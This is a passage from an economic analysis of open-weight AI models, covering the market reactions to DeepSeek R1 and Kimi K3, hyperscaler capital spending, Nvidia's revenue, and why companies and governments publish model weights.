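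Prices later recovered somewhat. DeepSeek ended an introductory discount on its V3 model in February 2025, which raised the price of a million output tokens from 2 yuan to 8. Z.ai raised the price of its coding subscription by at least 30 percent in February 2026, when it released GLM-5. K3 cost five to seven times as much per token as R1 had eighteen months earlier. The companies that survived the price war could charge for their models, even though anyone could download the weights, once customers wanted those models for difficult work and demand exceeded what the companies' chips could serve.

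## Stock prices and capital spending after major open releases

AI prices and revenue reflect how open models have already changed the commercial reward for reaching the frontier. Share prices depend on how investors expect that reward to change, and capital spending depends on what companies expect. Investors and companies disagreed after DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. Investors sold chipmakers' shares because they thought companies would need fewer chips, but within three weeks the biggest chip buyers had announced record capital budgets.

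### Two sell-offs with different losers

Taboga compares share price changes around the releases of R1 and Kimi K3. He measures each change from the close on the first day of a window to the close on the last. The R1 window runs from Friday, January 24 to Monday, January 27, 2025, so it covers a single trading day's change. The K3 window runs from July 15 to July 17, 2026.

| | Around R1 | Around K3 |
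|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology companies) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (semiconductor companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | No shares yet | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | No shares yet | −17.1% |
| OpenAI futures | No data | −5.0% |
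| Anthropic futures | No data | −1.8% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. In January 2025 it was Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use. DeepSeek had said that the computing to train V3, the model underlying R1, cost $5.6 million. The reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 cost about $294,000, according to a later peer-reviewed account. Stanford's AI Index had estimated $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. If anyone could build a frontier model for a few million dollars, the industry was planning to buy far too many chips. But DeepSeek's figure for V3 left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts soon questioned it.

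When chip stocks fell on January 27, 2025, investors were forecasting lower capital spending. The claim that open models calm the race also predicts lower spending, but on the grounds that developers have less to win. Investors seem to have thought that developers could win the same prize with fewer chips. Amazon and Meta, which buy chips in huge quantities, didn't lose value that day.

K3 came with no comparable claim about cheap training, and its price was much closer to those of the leading closed models. Z.ai and MiniMax had the heaviest losses. Before K3, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had the highest score of any open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index, and MiniMax's M3 was the only open model that accepted images and video. K3 gave customers another supplier of a similar product. Investors apparently expected the two companies to earn less, while Moonshot, K3's developer, was reportedly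 seeking a stock market listing at about $30 billion, a hundred times its annual recurring revenue.

The futures on OpenAI and Anthropic let traders bet on the value of shares that were not yet publicly traded. They trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, often in small amounts, so Taboga warns against comparing them directly with ordinary shares. If the futures prices are taken at face value, Anthropic lost less than the Nasdaq 100. That would be surprising if investors had thought K3 removed most of what a leading company with closed models could earn.

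In both episodes, developers released near-frontier weights for free or promised to, but chip shares fell much further when the release came with a claim of very cheap training. This suggests that the cost claim mattered more than the free weights in January 2025, although two episodes are too few to be confident.

### Why neither sell-off proves a cause

An event study tries to separate the effect of a company's own news from the market's general movement. The simplest version subtracts the change in an index from the change in a share price. Nvidia lost 14 percentage points more than the Nasdaq 100 around R1 but only 1.5 points more around K3, while Meta gained 4.9 points on the index around R1 and lost 2.1 around K3. The subtraction understates Nvidia's loss a little, because Nvidia is a large part of the index. It also can't remove the effects of other news, such as the companies' earnings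 or the renewed war with Iran around K3's release. Such news could have hidden part of the releases' effect as easily as inflated it, so Taboga doesn't treat the losses even as upper limits on that effect.

The choice of dates matters more for R1. DeepSeek published the weights on January 20, and Nvidia's shares rose from about $138 to $143 over that week. They fell 17 percent to about $118 on January 27, then rose to $129 the next day, about 6 percent below the last close before the release. The one-day fall wiped out roughly $589 billion, which *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the largest single-day loss of value in stock market history.

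*Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), which tracks reactions to R1 in posts on a social network, also uses January 27, because by then DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's US store and the market's fall was in the news. That date is reasonable for a study of public attention, but a study of share prices that chooses the day prices fell is guaranteed to find a large fall.

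Neither window includes the date the weights were released. R1's weights had already been public for a week. Moonshot published K3's full weights on July 27, ten days after the window closed, according to Huxiu's *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* (2026), a Chinese commentary. Investors were reacting to news about a model's cost or quality, and open weights were one part of that news. Björkegren's study of bond yields around 47 open and closed releases better separates the effect of open weights from that of cost or quality, but bond yields provide little information about any single industry.

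Even a perfectly measured fall in share prices would show only that investors expected lower profits. Both the claim that open models calm the race and the reply to it predict lower profits. Investors also care about the strategic benefits of winning the race only when those benefits lead to sales, such as government contracts.

### Budgets before and after four open releases

The table shows quarterly capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the four largest spenders on data centers, alongside four open-weight releases, including Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. It uses the companies' earnings statements and includes finance leases for Meta and Microsoft. Amazon's figures in the two 2026 rows also include finance leases and come from *Follow the CAPEX* by Fitzgerald (2026), an independent analyst. The rounded figures for April to June 2026 are calculated from growth rates that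 Fitzgerald also gives.

| Quarter | Timing | Alphabet ($ billion) | Amazon ($ billion) | Meta ($ billion) | Microsoft ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr–Jun 2023 | Last before Llama 2 (July 18, 2023) | 6.9 | 11.5 | 6.4 | 10.7 | 35.5 |
| Apr–Jun 2024 | Last before Llama 3.1 (July 23, 2024) | 13.2 | 17.6 | 8.5 | 19.0 | 58.3 |
| Oct–Dec 2024 | Last before R1 (January 20, 2025) | 14.3 | 27.8 | 14.8 | 22.6 | 79.5 |
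| Oct–Dec 2025 | A year later | 27.9 | 39.5 | 22.1 | 37.5 | 127.0 |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | Last before K3 (July 16, 2026) | 45 | 55 | 31 | 41 | 172 |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | K3's quarter | 51.4 | 78.7 | 34.9 | 45.2 | 210.2 |

Capital spending rose after every release, but it was also rising before each one, so the increases are weak evidence of the releases' effect. Growth rates are slightly more informative. The four companies raised their quarterly spending by 77 percent in the year before R1, from about $45 billion, and by 60 percent in the year after. That slowdown could support the view that open models calm the race, but the increase in dollars was larger in the second year, and annual growth had reached 84 percent by the third quarter of 2026.

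The companies' forecasts are more useful, because a manager who changes plans after a release can revise the forecast long before the change appears in spending. The next table shows the forecasts before and after each release, in billions of dollars. The Llama rows include only Meta because it gave a range for the whole year.

| Release | Company and year | Forecast before | First forecast after | Later forecast or outcome |
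|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Meta, 2023 | 30–33 | 27–30 | Spent 28.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta, 2024 | 35–40 | 37–40 | Spent 39.2 |
| R1 | Meta, 2025 | None | 60–65 | Spent 72.2 |
| R1 | Alphabet, 2025 | An increase, with no figure | 75 | Spent 91.4 |
| R1 | Amazon, 2025 | None | About 100 | Spent about 130 |
| R1 | Microsoft, year to June 2025 | 80 for AI data centers | Next two quarters close to the last | Spent 88 in total |
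| K3 | Alphabet, 2026 | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 in October |
| K3 | Amazon, 2026 | 200 | 220 | 220 in October |
| K3 | Meta, 2026 | 125–145 | 130–145 | 135–145 in October |
| K3 | Microsoft, 2026 | 140 or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 175 | 170 in October |

Meta made the only cut to capital spending soon after a release, eight days after Llama 2 came out. It attributed the cut to savings on non-AI servers and projects delayed into 2024, and said it had not reduced its overall spending plans.

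After R1, the companies set high budgets and then exceeded them. Alphabet spent 22 percent more than its February forecast, and Amazon spent about 30 percent more than its own. Meta raised its range several times, and by October 2025 it expected to spend $70–72 billion, Newsday reported. If R1 had persuaded the companies to build fewer data centers, they should have set lower budgets and spent less than planned.

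The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025. After their first-quarter earnings in 2026, the Financial Times put their plans for the year at about $725 billion. On July 22, six days after K3 came out, Alphabet raised its forecast by $15 billion, to well above the $187.8 billion that analysts expected, according to S&P Global (2026). Amazon raised its forecast by $20 billion. Fitzgerald's October total is still only $720–740 billion, probably because Microsoft's financial year ends in June and is counted differently in the Financial Times figure.

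The July increases can't be a response to K3, because six days is too short to rewrite a budget of that size. The changes between July and October could be. Over those three months, Alphabet and Amazon kept their forecasts, Meta added $5 billion to the bottom of its range, and Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because of late deliveries from outside suppliers. In the same months of 2025, Alphabet and Amazon had each raised their forecasts by about $7 billion. This is a faint sign of slower growth after K3, but late deliveries explain some of it, and forecasts have little room to move in the last quarter of a year. Amazon's forecast may also be out of date. The company spent $175.7 billion on property and equipment in the first nine months, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish financial report. The forecast would therefore leave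 only about $44 billion for the fourth quarter, after more than $75 billion in the third.

### Stargate and OpenAI's plans

OpenAI doesn't appear in the tables because it mostly rents computing power instead of building data centers, so much of its spending appears in the accounts of Microsoft, Oracle and other suppliers. Its best-known plan is Stargate, which it announced at the White House with SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investment firm MGX on January 21, 2025, the day after R1 came out. The partners said they would invest $500 billion over four years in American data centers for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion. The idea predated R1, since The Information, a technology news site, had reported in March 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing a $100 billion supercomputer also called Stargate.

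OpenAI's commitments grew quickly after that. In 2025 it signed agreements with Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Oracle, among others, and late in the year its chief executive, Sam Altman, put the total at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing through 2030. That averages roughly $120 billion a year, compared with $175 billion for Altman's total.

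The growth in 2025 fits the reply, since OpenAI bought far more computing power after a free model matched its best reasoning model. The reduction in 2026 fits Nathan Lambert's argument that investors limit what a developer can spend. But OpenAI was also losing ground to Google and Anthropic at the time, and investors doubted that any plausible revenue could pay for $1.4 trillion of equipment. Neither change can be traced to open models in particular.

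SpaceX, which owns the Grok developer xAI, has joined the largest spenders. It planned $88.1 billion of investment for 2026 and $278 billion for 2027, mainly for its Colossus data centers in Tennessee, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report. Grok 4.5 was already priced below several open-weight models, so the company apparently still thinks building on this scale is worthwhile while prices are falling.

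### How much of the spending goes to training

Companies' statements rarely separate spending on training from spending on serving. Alphabet, for example, said that about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment and 35 percent to data centers. This breakdown doesn't show how much of the server spending was for training and how much was for serving.

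On Alphabet's *2024 Q4 Earnings Call*, two weeks after R1 came out, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that the share of spending on inference had been rising relative to training for three years. He expected reasoning models to speed up this shift because they do much more computing for each answer.

Estimates for OpenAI from Epoch AI and from Sevilla and colleagues support the same conclusion. By these estimates, its research computing less than doubled from 2024 to 2025, while spending on serving users grew about fivefold, from about $2 billion in 2024 to an annual rate of nearly $10 billion in late 2025. The growth in OpenAI's computing thus came mainly from use. At Anthropic, however, research, training and the company's own use of Claude still took most of the chips in the first half of 2026.

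Epoch AI also estimates how many arithmetic operations individual training runs used. Its estimates are about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 in 2023, 4 × 10²⁵ for the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the largest runs grew roughly fourfold a year. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3, far fewer than were used for GPT-4 almost two years earlier.

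GPT-5 is the main exception, because OpenAI used less computing power to train it than it had used for GPT-4.5 a few months before. Models first learn to predict enormous amounts of text (pre-training), then learn to carry out tasks, often by trial and error (post-training). According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had found that extra computing power brought much larger improvements in post-training, so it could outperform GPT-4.5 by doing more post-training on a smaller model. Applying the new methods at the scale of GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments and more time, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose not to wait because of strong market pressure.

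If that is right, competition made this training run smaller, because training less let the company release a model sooner. A drop in the computing power used for training could therefore be a sign of a faster race. Epoch AI expected the next generation to need more computing power again, as post-training runs grew and new data centers opened.

### Nvidia's revenue and the Jevons effect

Nvidia's sales are the clearest test of what investors feared in January 2025, that developers would buy fewer chips. Its revenue was $26 billion in the quarter ending in April 2024, $44 billion a year later and $82 billion a year after that. Annual growth rose from 69 to 86 percent in the year after R1, and the company reported $96.2 billion for the quarter to late July 2026, more than double the year before. Investors who sold because of that fear were wrong about at least the next eighteen months. But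 these sales don't independently confirm the spending in the tables above, because the four companies are among Nvidia's largest customers and much of the same money is counted in both.

Taboga and many others attribute the growth to the Jevons effect, named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines were increasing Britain's use of coal. When a machine uses less of a resource for each job, the job gets cheaper, and people may order so many more jobs that total use of the resource goes up.

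How much this can explain chip sales depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. If use rises by about 1.1 percent for each 1 percent cut in price, in line with the estimate by Demirer and colleagues, halving the price multiplies use by 2 to the power of 1.1, or about 2.14. The effect on chip sales also depends on why the price fell.

- If developers find a way to produce each answer with half the chips, customers buy 2.14 times as many answers, and the industry needs about 1.07 times as many chips.
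- If competition removes the seller's margin and each answer still takes the same chips, the industry needs 2.14 times as many.

An efficiency gain alone would therefore have raised chip use by only about 7 percent, far less than Nvidia's growth. For a halving of the price to produce 86 percent growth, buyers would have to respond almost twice as strongly as the estimate implies. They may do so in the long run, since the estimate covers the short run and companies take time to redesign their work around cheap AI. Better models and new uses probably account for much of the remaining growth.

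Open release mostly works in the second way, because hosts compete away the margin. In the example, the sellers' revenue rises by 7 percent while their chip use more than doubles, which benefits chip sellers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in July 2026 that free AI benefits hardware, chips and data centers, and that the market had misjudged first DeepSeek and then Kimi, according to Huxiu.

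Reports from investment firms support his view. Citadel Securities found that falling prices per token were increasing use and total spending on AI, and Morgan Stanley expected Chinese competition to add to demand for computing power, as Mills reported in September. Alphabet's figures are consistent with that view. Google's models processed almost 32 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2026, four times as many as a year earlier, and the company's cloud revenue rose by 103 percent, according to Ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. Alphabet's capital spending rose by 114 percent over the same period, about as fast as its cloud revenue.

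The Jevons effect is compatible with the claim that open models lower the stakes of the race. Developers could cut research while cloud companies built more data centers to serve cheap models, and total capital spending would still rise. Amazon's plans look partly like this. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, justified them in October by saying that Amazon's cloud business could grow by more than 40 percent a year in 2027 and 2028, which is a forecast about customer demand, not about having the best model.

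### Getting away from rivals, or carrying out old plans

Some of the spending looks like an attempt to get ahead. In its first forecast for 2026, Meta tied the increase to its core business and to Meta Superintelligence Labs, which develops its most advanced models. In October 2025, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had said he was focused on making Meta the leading frontier laboratory, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates*. Alphabet's managers said in July 2026 that the company's own AI chips went first to developing frontier models, according to an automatic summary of the earnings call in Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

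However, these companies were mostly trying to outrun rivals with closed models. Huxiu counts 21 changes in 39 months at the top of LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote between models' answers. The average stay was under two months, and the longest, by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was five. The four leading companies were within 25 rating points of each other, a gap too small for most users to notice. Under escape-competition theory, developers this close together should spend heavily to pull ahead, whether or not anyone publishes weights.

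Open models might have added to that pressure, but changes in how far they trail the frontier can't account for the increase in spending. Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight lag hardly changed between 2023 and early 2026, while the four companies' annual capital spending more than doubled. A short lag could still have raised spending throughout the period, but year-to-year comparisons wouldn't reveal that.

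Quick reactions are also weaker evidence of a release's influence than they seem. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) describes OpenAI's release of o3-mini on January 31, 2025 as a response to R1. But OpenAI had announced the model in December and said it would be ready around the end of January, so R1 can have changed the release date by a few days at most.

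Several of the large budgets also predate the releases. Alphabet told investors in October 2024 that it would spend more in 2025, and Meta forecast spending of $60–65 billion in the week before the January sell-off (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Asked about DeepSeek a few days later, Zuckerberg said it was too early to know what it meant for infrastructure and that he still expected heavy investment to be "a strategic advantage over time" (Constellation Research, *Meta on DeepSeek, custom silicon, AI optimizing engineering and business*). Pichai said Alphabet was investing because AI would keep getting cheaper to use, which would make more uses worthwhile. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued the same week as Zuckerberg that DeepSeek's costs were in line with an existing trend.

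Existing plans can explain why companies didn't cut their 2025 budgets in the weeks after R1, but not why they later exceeded those budgets by billions of dollars. They most likely spent more because of demand. Alphabet's finance chief had said in February that its cloud business had more orders for AI than it could fill, and sales kept accelerating.

Contracts will delay any response to K3 in the same way. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. These commitments are more than four times its 2026 capital budget. Even if Alphabet's managers decided in August that open models had made the frontier less profitable, they could not quickly cut spending already promised to suppliers. The first budgets that could reflect a change of mind are those for 2027 and later, and Amazon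 and Alphabet have both said theirs will be higher.

### The company that gave its models away

Meta is a useful test of all these explanations because it published the weights of its best models while its capital spending rose about as fast as any company's. It spent $28 billion in 2023, the year of Llama 2, and $72 billion in 2025, and it plans to spend $135–145 billion in 2026. Its company-wide research and development costs rose 67 percent in a year, to $21.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Meta (2026).

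Meta earned $59.4 billion of its $60.8 billion revenue that quarter from advertising. It had hardly any income from selling models that an open release could reduce, so its spending can't have been meant to protect profits on Llama. Meta could have wanted better recommendations and advertisements, enough capacity to serve AI to 3.6 billion daily users, or a place at the frontier for later products. Zuckerberg told investors in October 2026 that Meta's newer Muse models were expensive to run and would become profitable once their costs fell and their sales grew.

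Meta's example is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that free models calm the race, in which they remove the reason to build better ones. It is much weaker evidence about Anthropic and OpenAI, which have to pay for research with model sales or investors' money.

### Spending that outgrows the cash behind it

Lambert's version of the calming claim is about how much companies can afford to spend, and by late 2026 even the richest were near the limit of what they could pay for out of income. According to the Turkish report, the four companies made $401.7 billion in cash from their operations in the first nine months of 2025 and spent $257.4 billion on property and equipment. In the same months of 2026 they made $498 billion and spent $496.7 billion. Alphabet and Meta bought back no shares in that period, after spending over $66 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of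 2025.

By the third quarter, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta were each spending more than they brought in. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was about minus $45 billion, down from $36.4 billion a year earlier. Further growth has to be funded by borrowing or selling shares. According to Financial Times figures relayed by Finance.ua, Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta plans to sell $95 billion with backing from chipmakers.

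The companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their October results, with Alphabet's shares down 13 percent and Amazon's down 7 percent. Nvidia, which sells them chips, lost less in January 2025. Slower growth in Google's search business was one reason for Alphabet's fall, and there is no evidence that open models caused the losses. But if cheap models reduce what these companies can charge for AI, lenders and shareholders have more power to make them cut spending than in 2025, when the companies could pay for everything themselves. Jassy told investors in October that Amazon "can fund this plan", and Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend about $1 trillion in 2027 unless the industry agrees to slow down.

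## Why lagging firms and states release models openly

The claim that open models calm the race and the reply to it both assume that developers will keep giving away near-frontier models. Developers' reasons for doing so affect how long they will continue, and whether an open release eases the race or is another way of competing in it.

### Giving away what sells your product

The best-known commercial reason comes from programmer Joel Spolsky's essay *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002). A company sells more of its product when the product's complements, the things customers buy with it, become cheap commodities. Microsoft gave IBM a non-exclusive license to its operating system. Hundreds of other manufacturers then copied the IBM PC and drove its price down, and each cheap PC needed a copy of Microsoft's software. IBM later paid programmers to work on free business software because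 it was becoming a consulting company, and that software is a complement of consulting.

Publishing a model also costs the company whatever it could have earned by selling access to it. In a hypothetical example, a company earns $60 billion a year from advertising, and publishing its model would raise that by 1 percent, or $600 million, because outside programmers' improvements to the model would make the company's own services better.

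- If the model would earn $1 billion a year as a closed product and $200 million from hosting once it was public, publishing costs $800 million. The company keeps the weights.
- If the company has fallen behind, and the model would earn $300 million closed and $100 million public, publishing costs $200 million. The company releases the weights.
- A company with a $6 billion main business would gain only $60 million, so it stays closed in both cases.

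A lagging firm gives up little by releasing its model openly, and the release is worthwhile if the firm has a large business elsewhere. A startup that sells only models has no such business. Spolsky criticized Sun Microsystems for promoting free software while its Java language let programs run on any maker's computers, which pushed both Sun's software and its hardware toward commodity prices. Startups that publish their weights have a similar problem because any host can compete with them to serve the model, so they depend on investors who expect them to make money some other way later.

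A company can undercut a rival's prices without publishing weights. Meta sold access to Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, for less than most comparable models cost. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports Mark Zuckerberg's complaint that other labs' prices carry "very high margins", and notes that Meta, like Google, can subsidize its models from advertising. But a company can reverse a price cut. Customers can build on an open model without fearing a later price rise, because the developer can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. Other companies can also serve the model on their own chips, which matters to a developer short of capacity, as Moonshot was when it launched K3.

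### How a lead affects the decision

Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, tested whether developers with better models are less likely to publish them. The data cover 86 language models with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing earns about 25 out of 100. The regression is:

open = α + β(Q − Q*) + γX + error

Here "open" is 1 if the developer published the model and 0 if not, Q is the model's score, Q* is the score of the best open model at the time, and X stands for other characteristics, such as whether the developer is a for-profit company. The estimate of β is between −0.010 and −0.011, so a model 10 points ahead of the best open one was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be released openly than one that matched it. Once the equation includes the lead, the score itself makes no difference.

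For-profit developers were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely to publish than nonprofit developers. But Google, Meta and Microsoft were 21 points more likely to publish than other for-profit developers, which made them about as likely to publish as nonprofits. This fits the complement argument, since all three have large businesses that better AI can improve.

The result is a correlation across companies, and the regression doesn't follow any one company as its position changes. OpenAI and Anthropic built many of the models with the largest leads and keep nearly everything closed, so their general policies, more than the size of each model's lead, could explain part of the pattern. MMLU scores are also missing for many models. The paper appeared two days after DeepSeek published R1, so the sample includes none of the strong Chinese releases since.

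Habibi's theory explains why a large company would want outside help with its language model. Even the biggest companies own only a small share of the products that could use one. Microsoft's patent applications on generating text covered 12 percent of the technology categories found across all such applications, and IBM's covered 25 percent. A company with few uses for the model gains little from other people's improvements, and one that owned nearly all the uses could make the improvements itself. Companies in between therefore have the most reason to publish their models.

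To see whether outsiders respond to open releases, Habibi compared about 6,400 language-model researchers with 4,800 programmers on popular projects unrelated to AI, before and after Meta released LLaMA in February 2023. The researchers' activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code, rose by 40 to 140 percent relative to the programmers', depending on the method. AI research was booming that spring and GPT-4 came out less than three weeks after LLaMA, so LLaMA's release probably explains only part of the increase. If it explains much of the increase, open release speeds up the field even when the developer only wants to improve its own products.

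The theory also bears on whether free models calm the race. If the best free model is mediocre, both small and large companies may profit from training a better one, but if it is good, only large companies are likely to. Consistent with this, Chinese startups such as 01.AI gave up training very large models while Alibaba and Tencent continued. The theory predicts that a developer far ahead of the best open model gains by slowing open development, and Habibi links this to large companies' calls for regulation.

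Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion from a game between a developer and a specialist company that adapts its model. Greater openness makes the model cheaper for the specialist to improve but replaces the developer's fees with a gain in reputation. If the model is weak and the gain in reputation small, the developer opens it partway so that the specialist will improve it. If the model is strong enough to sell without those improvements, the developer keeps it closed. Because the game has only one developer, it can't show whether this choice depends on the model's quality or on its lead over rivals' models. Habibi's regression suggests that it depends on the lead.

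### Meta's three changes of policy

Meta first offered LLaMA to researchers under a license that barred commercial use, and in July 2023 released Llama 2 on terms that let most companies use it in their products. Zuckerberg explained his case for open models when he released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He said Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and he didn't want Meta to depend on another company's closed AI. He also expected so much competition that publishing one model would not give away a lasting advantage. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research" the way it would for companies that sell access to their models.

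Only the point about lasting advantage depends on Meta's position in the race. Meta could easily make that point while other companies had better models, but a company with a large lead would have an advantage to lose by releasing its models openly.

In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published as models grew more powerful. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing the weights. According to Fortune (2026), hardly anyone except selected partners could use it outside Meta's own apps, which made it more restricted than the models its rivals sold. Yet Meta had not caught up. *Life After Llama*, a report on the launch, notes that Muse Spark led some tests of health questions and image understanding but fell short in coding and agentic work. Neither Meta's lagging position nor its advertising business explains this change well. Meta had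 just spent heavily on its new Superintelligence Labs and may have been planning for a lead it didn't yet have.

Meta changed its policy again on August 10, 2026, when it released Muse Glimmer, a family of small open-weight models that run on a laptop, and promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, suggests that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that the promise gave it a political argument for government support. In an essay published the same day, Zuckerberg urged Washington, in return, to remove obstacles that Chinese developers don't face, including limits on training data.

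On October 12 Meta announced two closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, which it claimed rival the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Three days later it released Muse Spark Open, which its AI chief called the most capable American open-weight model so far, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026). Customers could use it almost at once through hosts such as Fireworks AI, Groq and Together AI, as Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports. Like Google, which has for years offered closed Gemini models and smaller open Gemma models, Meta now releases open models that put pressure on other companies' cheaper products and keeps closed the model it hopes to charge the most for.

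### DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI

The table covers five other developers that have published weights. The gaps come from measures discussed earlier and from the companies' release dates, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Developer | What it mainly sells | How far behind it was | What it did as open models caught up |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Cheap access to its own models | About seven months behind GPT-4o with V3 | Loosened its license |
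| Alibaba | Online shopping and cloud computing | Level with some leading US models by mid-2026 | Kept some models closed and published others |
| Moonshot | Access to its Kimi models | 4.8 months behind Claude Opus 4.5 | Added a license condition, but still published K3 |
| Nvidia | Chips | Behind the best Chinese open models in mid-2026 | Kept publishing |
| OpenAI | Closed models and subscriptions | Its open models were close to its own four-month-old o4-mini | Kept its best models closed |

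The complement argument fits DeepSeek worst, because the company grew out of a hedge fund and has no large business that free models would help. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet Waves in July 2024 that keeping a model closed only briefly protects a company from being overtaken, and that publishing was more a cultural act than a commercial one. DeepSeek has continued to release its models openly as they have improved, which suggests that a founder's convictions and a patient backer can sustain open release without a complementary business.

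Moonshot needs customers outside China, and many American companies won't send their data to a Chinese supplier. Publishing the weights lets those companies run Kimi on American servers. Moonshot was the only seller of K3 for about eleven days, then published the weights even though the model rivaled the American leaders in several areas. If Moonshot goes public, as it reportedly plans to, shareholders may want it to keep more of the income that now goes to companies hosting its models.

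Alderson reports that Alibaba increasingly put models on its own paid service first and never published the weights of some versions. But Mint's *Top American AI execs sound alarm on Chinese models* counts Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, which appeared within days of K3, among the new open-weight models. Alibaba earns money from cloud computing whichever model its customers run, so it can afford either to publish weights or to withhold them.

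Nvidia has the clearest reason to keep releasing open models, since its Nemotron models don't take sales away from its chips. It has also invested in Reflection AI, a startup that raised $2 billion in 2025 to build American open models at the frontier but still hadn't released one by July 2026. But OpenAI and Anthropic account for much of the demand for Nvidia's chips. If free models ruined them, Nvidia would lose large customers, so it gains most from open models that are good enough to spread AI widely but not to stop the race.

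OpenAI was already among the leaders when it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. State of AI's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* puts them a tier below the frontier, near o4-mini, which OpenAI had launched that April. Two days after the open release, OpenAI launched GPT-5 as a closed model. A leader can lose little by giving away a model one tier below the frontier, because free models would soon reach that level anyway, and the release hurts followers that still charge for models of that quality.

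### What governments say they want

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, argues that open models let startups avoid dependence on one supplier, let businesses and agencies keep sensitive data on their own machines, and make academic research possible. It adds that open models could become global standards and therefore have "geostrategic value", and that the United States needs leading open models "founded on American values". The plan leaves the decision to publish to each developer and has the government help, for example by making computing power easier for startups and academics to get. Dean Ball, one of the plan's main drafters, later complained that open models deter investment.

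China's State Council issued guidelines in August 2025 on spreading AI through the economy. They support open-source communities, encourage universities to give students and staff credit for open-source work, and call for open-source projects with international influence.

Both governments want others to adopt their country's models. Neither lists denying foreign companies their profits among its aims, but widespread adoption of free models would reduce rivals' sales whether or not officials intended it. The State of AI essay infers a broader purpose, describing release policy as industrial policy because each installation draws programmers and tools toward the country that built the model. Ball predicts that a world dominated by open weights would end with the state providing AI as a public good, which he says is what China proposes.

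The policies could plausibly have these effects, but that isn't evidence of a plan to deprive American laboratories of money. A government would be unlikely to announce such a plan, so its absence from public documents doesn't rule it out. But the behavior of Chinese developers has simpler explanations. They need to win over foreign customers who don't trust them, get more chips, and attract engineers who like to publish. These reasons would apply without any instruction from Beijing.

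A state's reasons for supporting open models are also a poor guide to whether it will slow down. The American plan describes open models as a way to lead, and officials who want foreign adoption for strategic reasons have a reason to fund better models even if nobody can sell them at a profit.

### The argument over Chinese models in July 2026

Kimi K3 divided the American AI industry over open models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published on July 24, asked the government for more computing power for startups, shared training data and no premature restrictions on open models. Its signatories, who include Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI but not Anthropic, accept that nobody can recall published weights, but argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway and that defenders need comparable models. On the same day, nearly 200 startups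 warned that a ban on Chinese open models would kill hundreds of startups and hand the market to Anthropic, according to Constantin's *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (2026).

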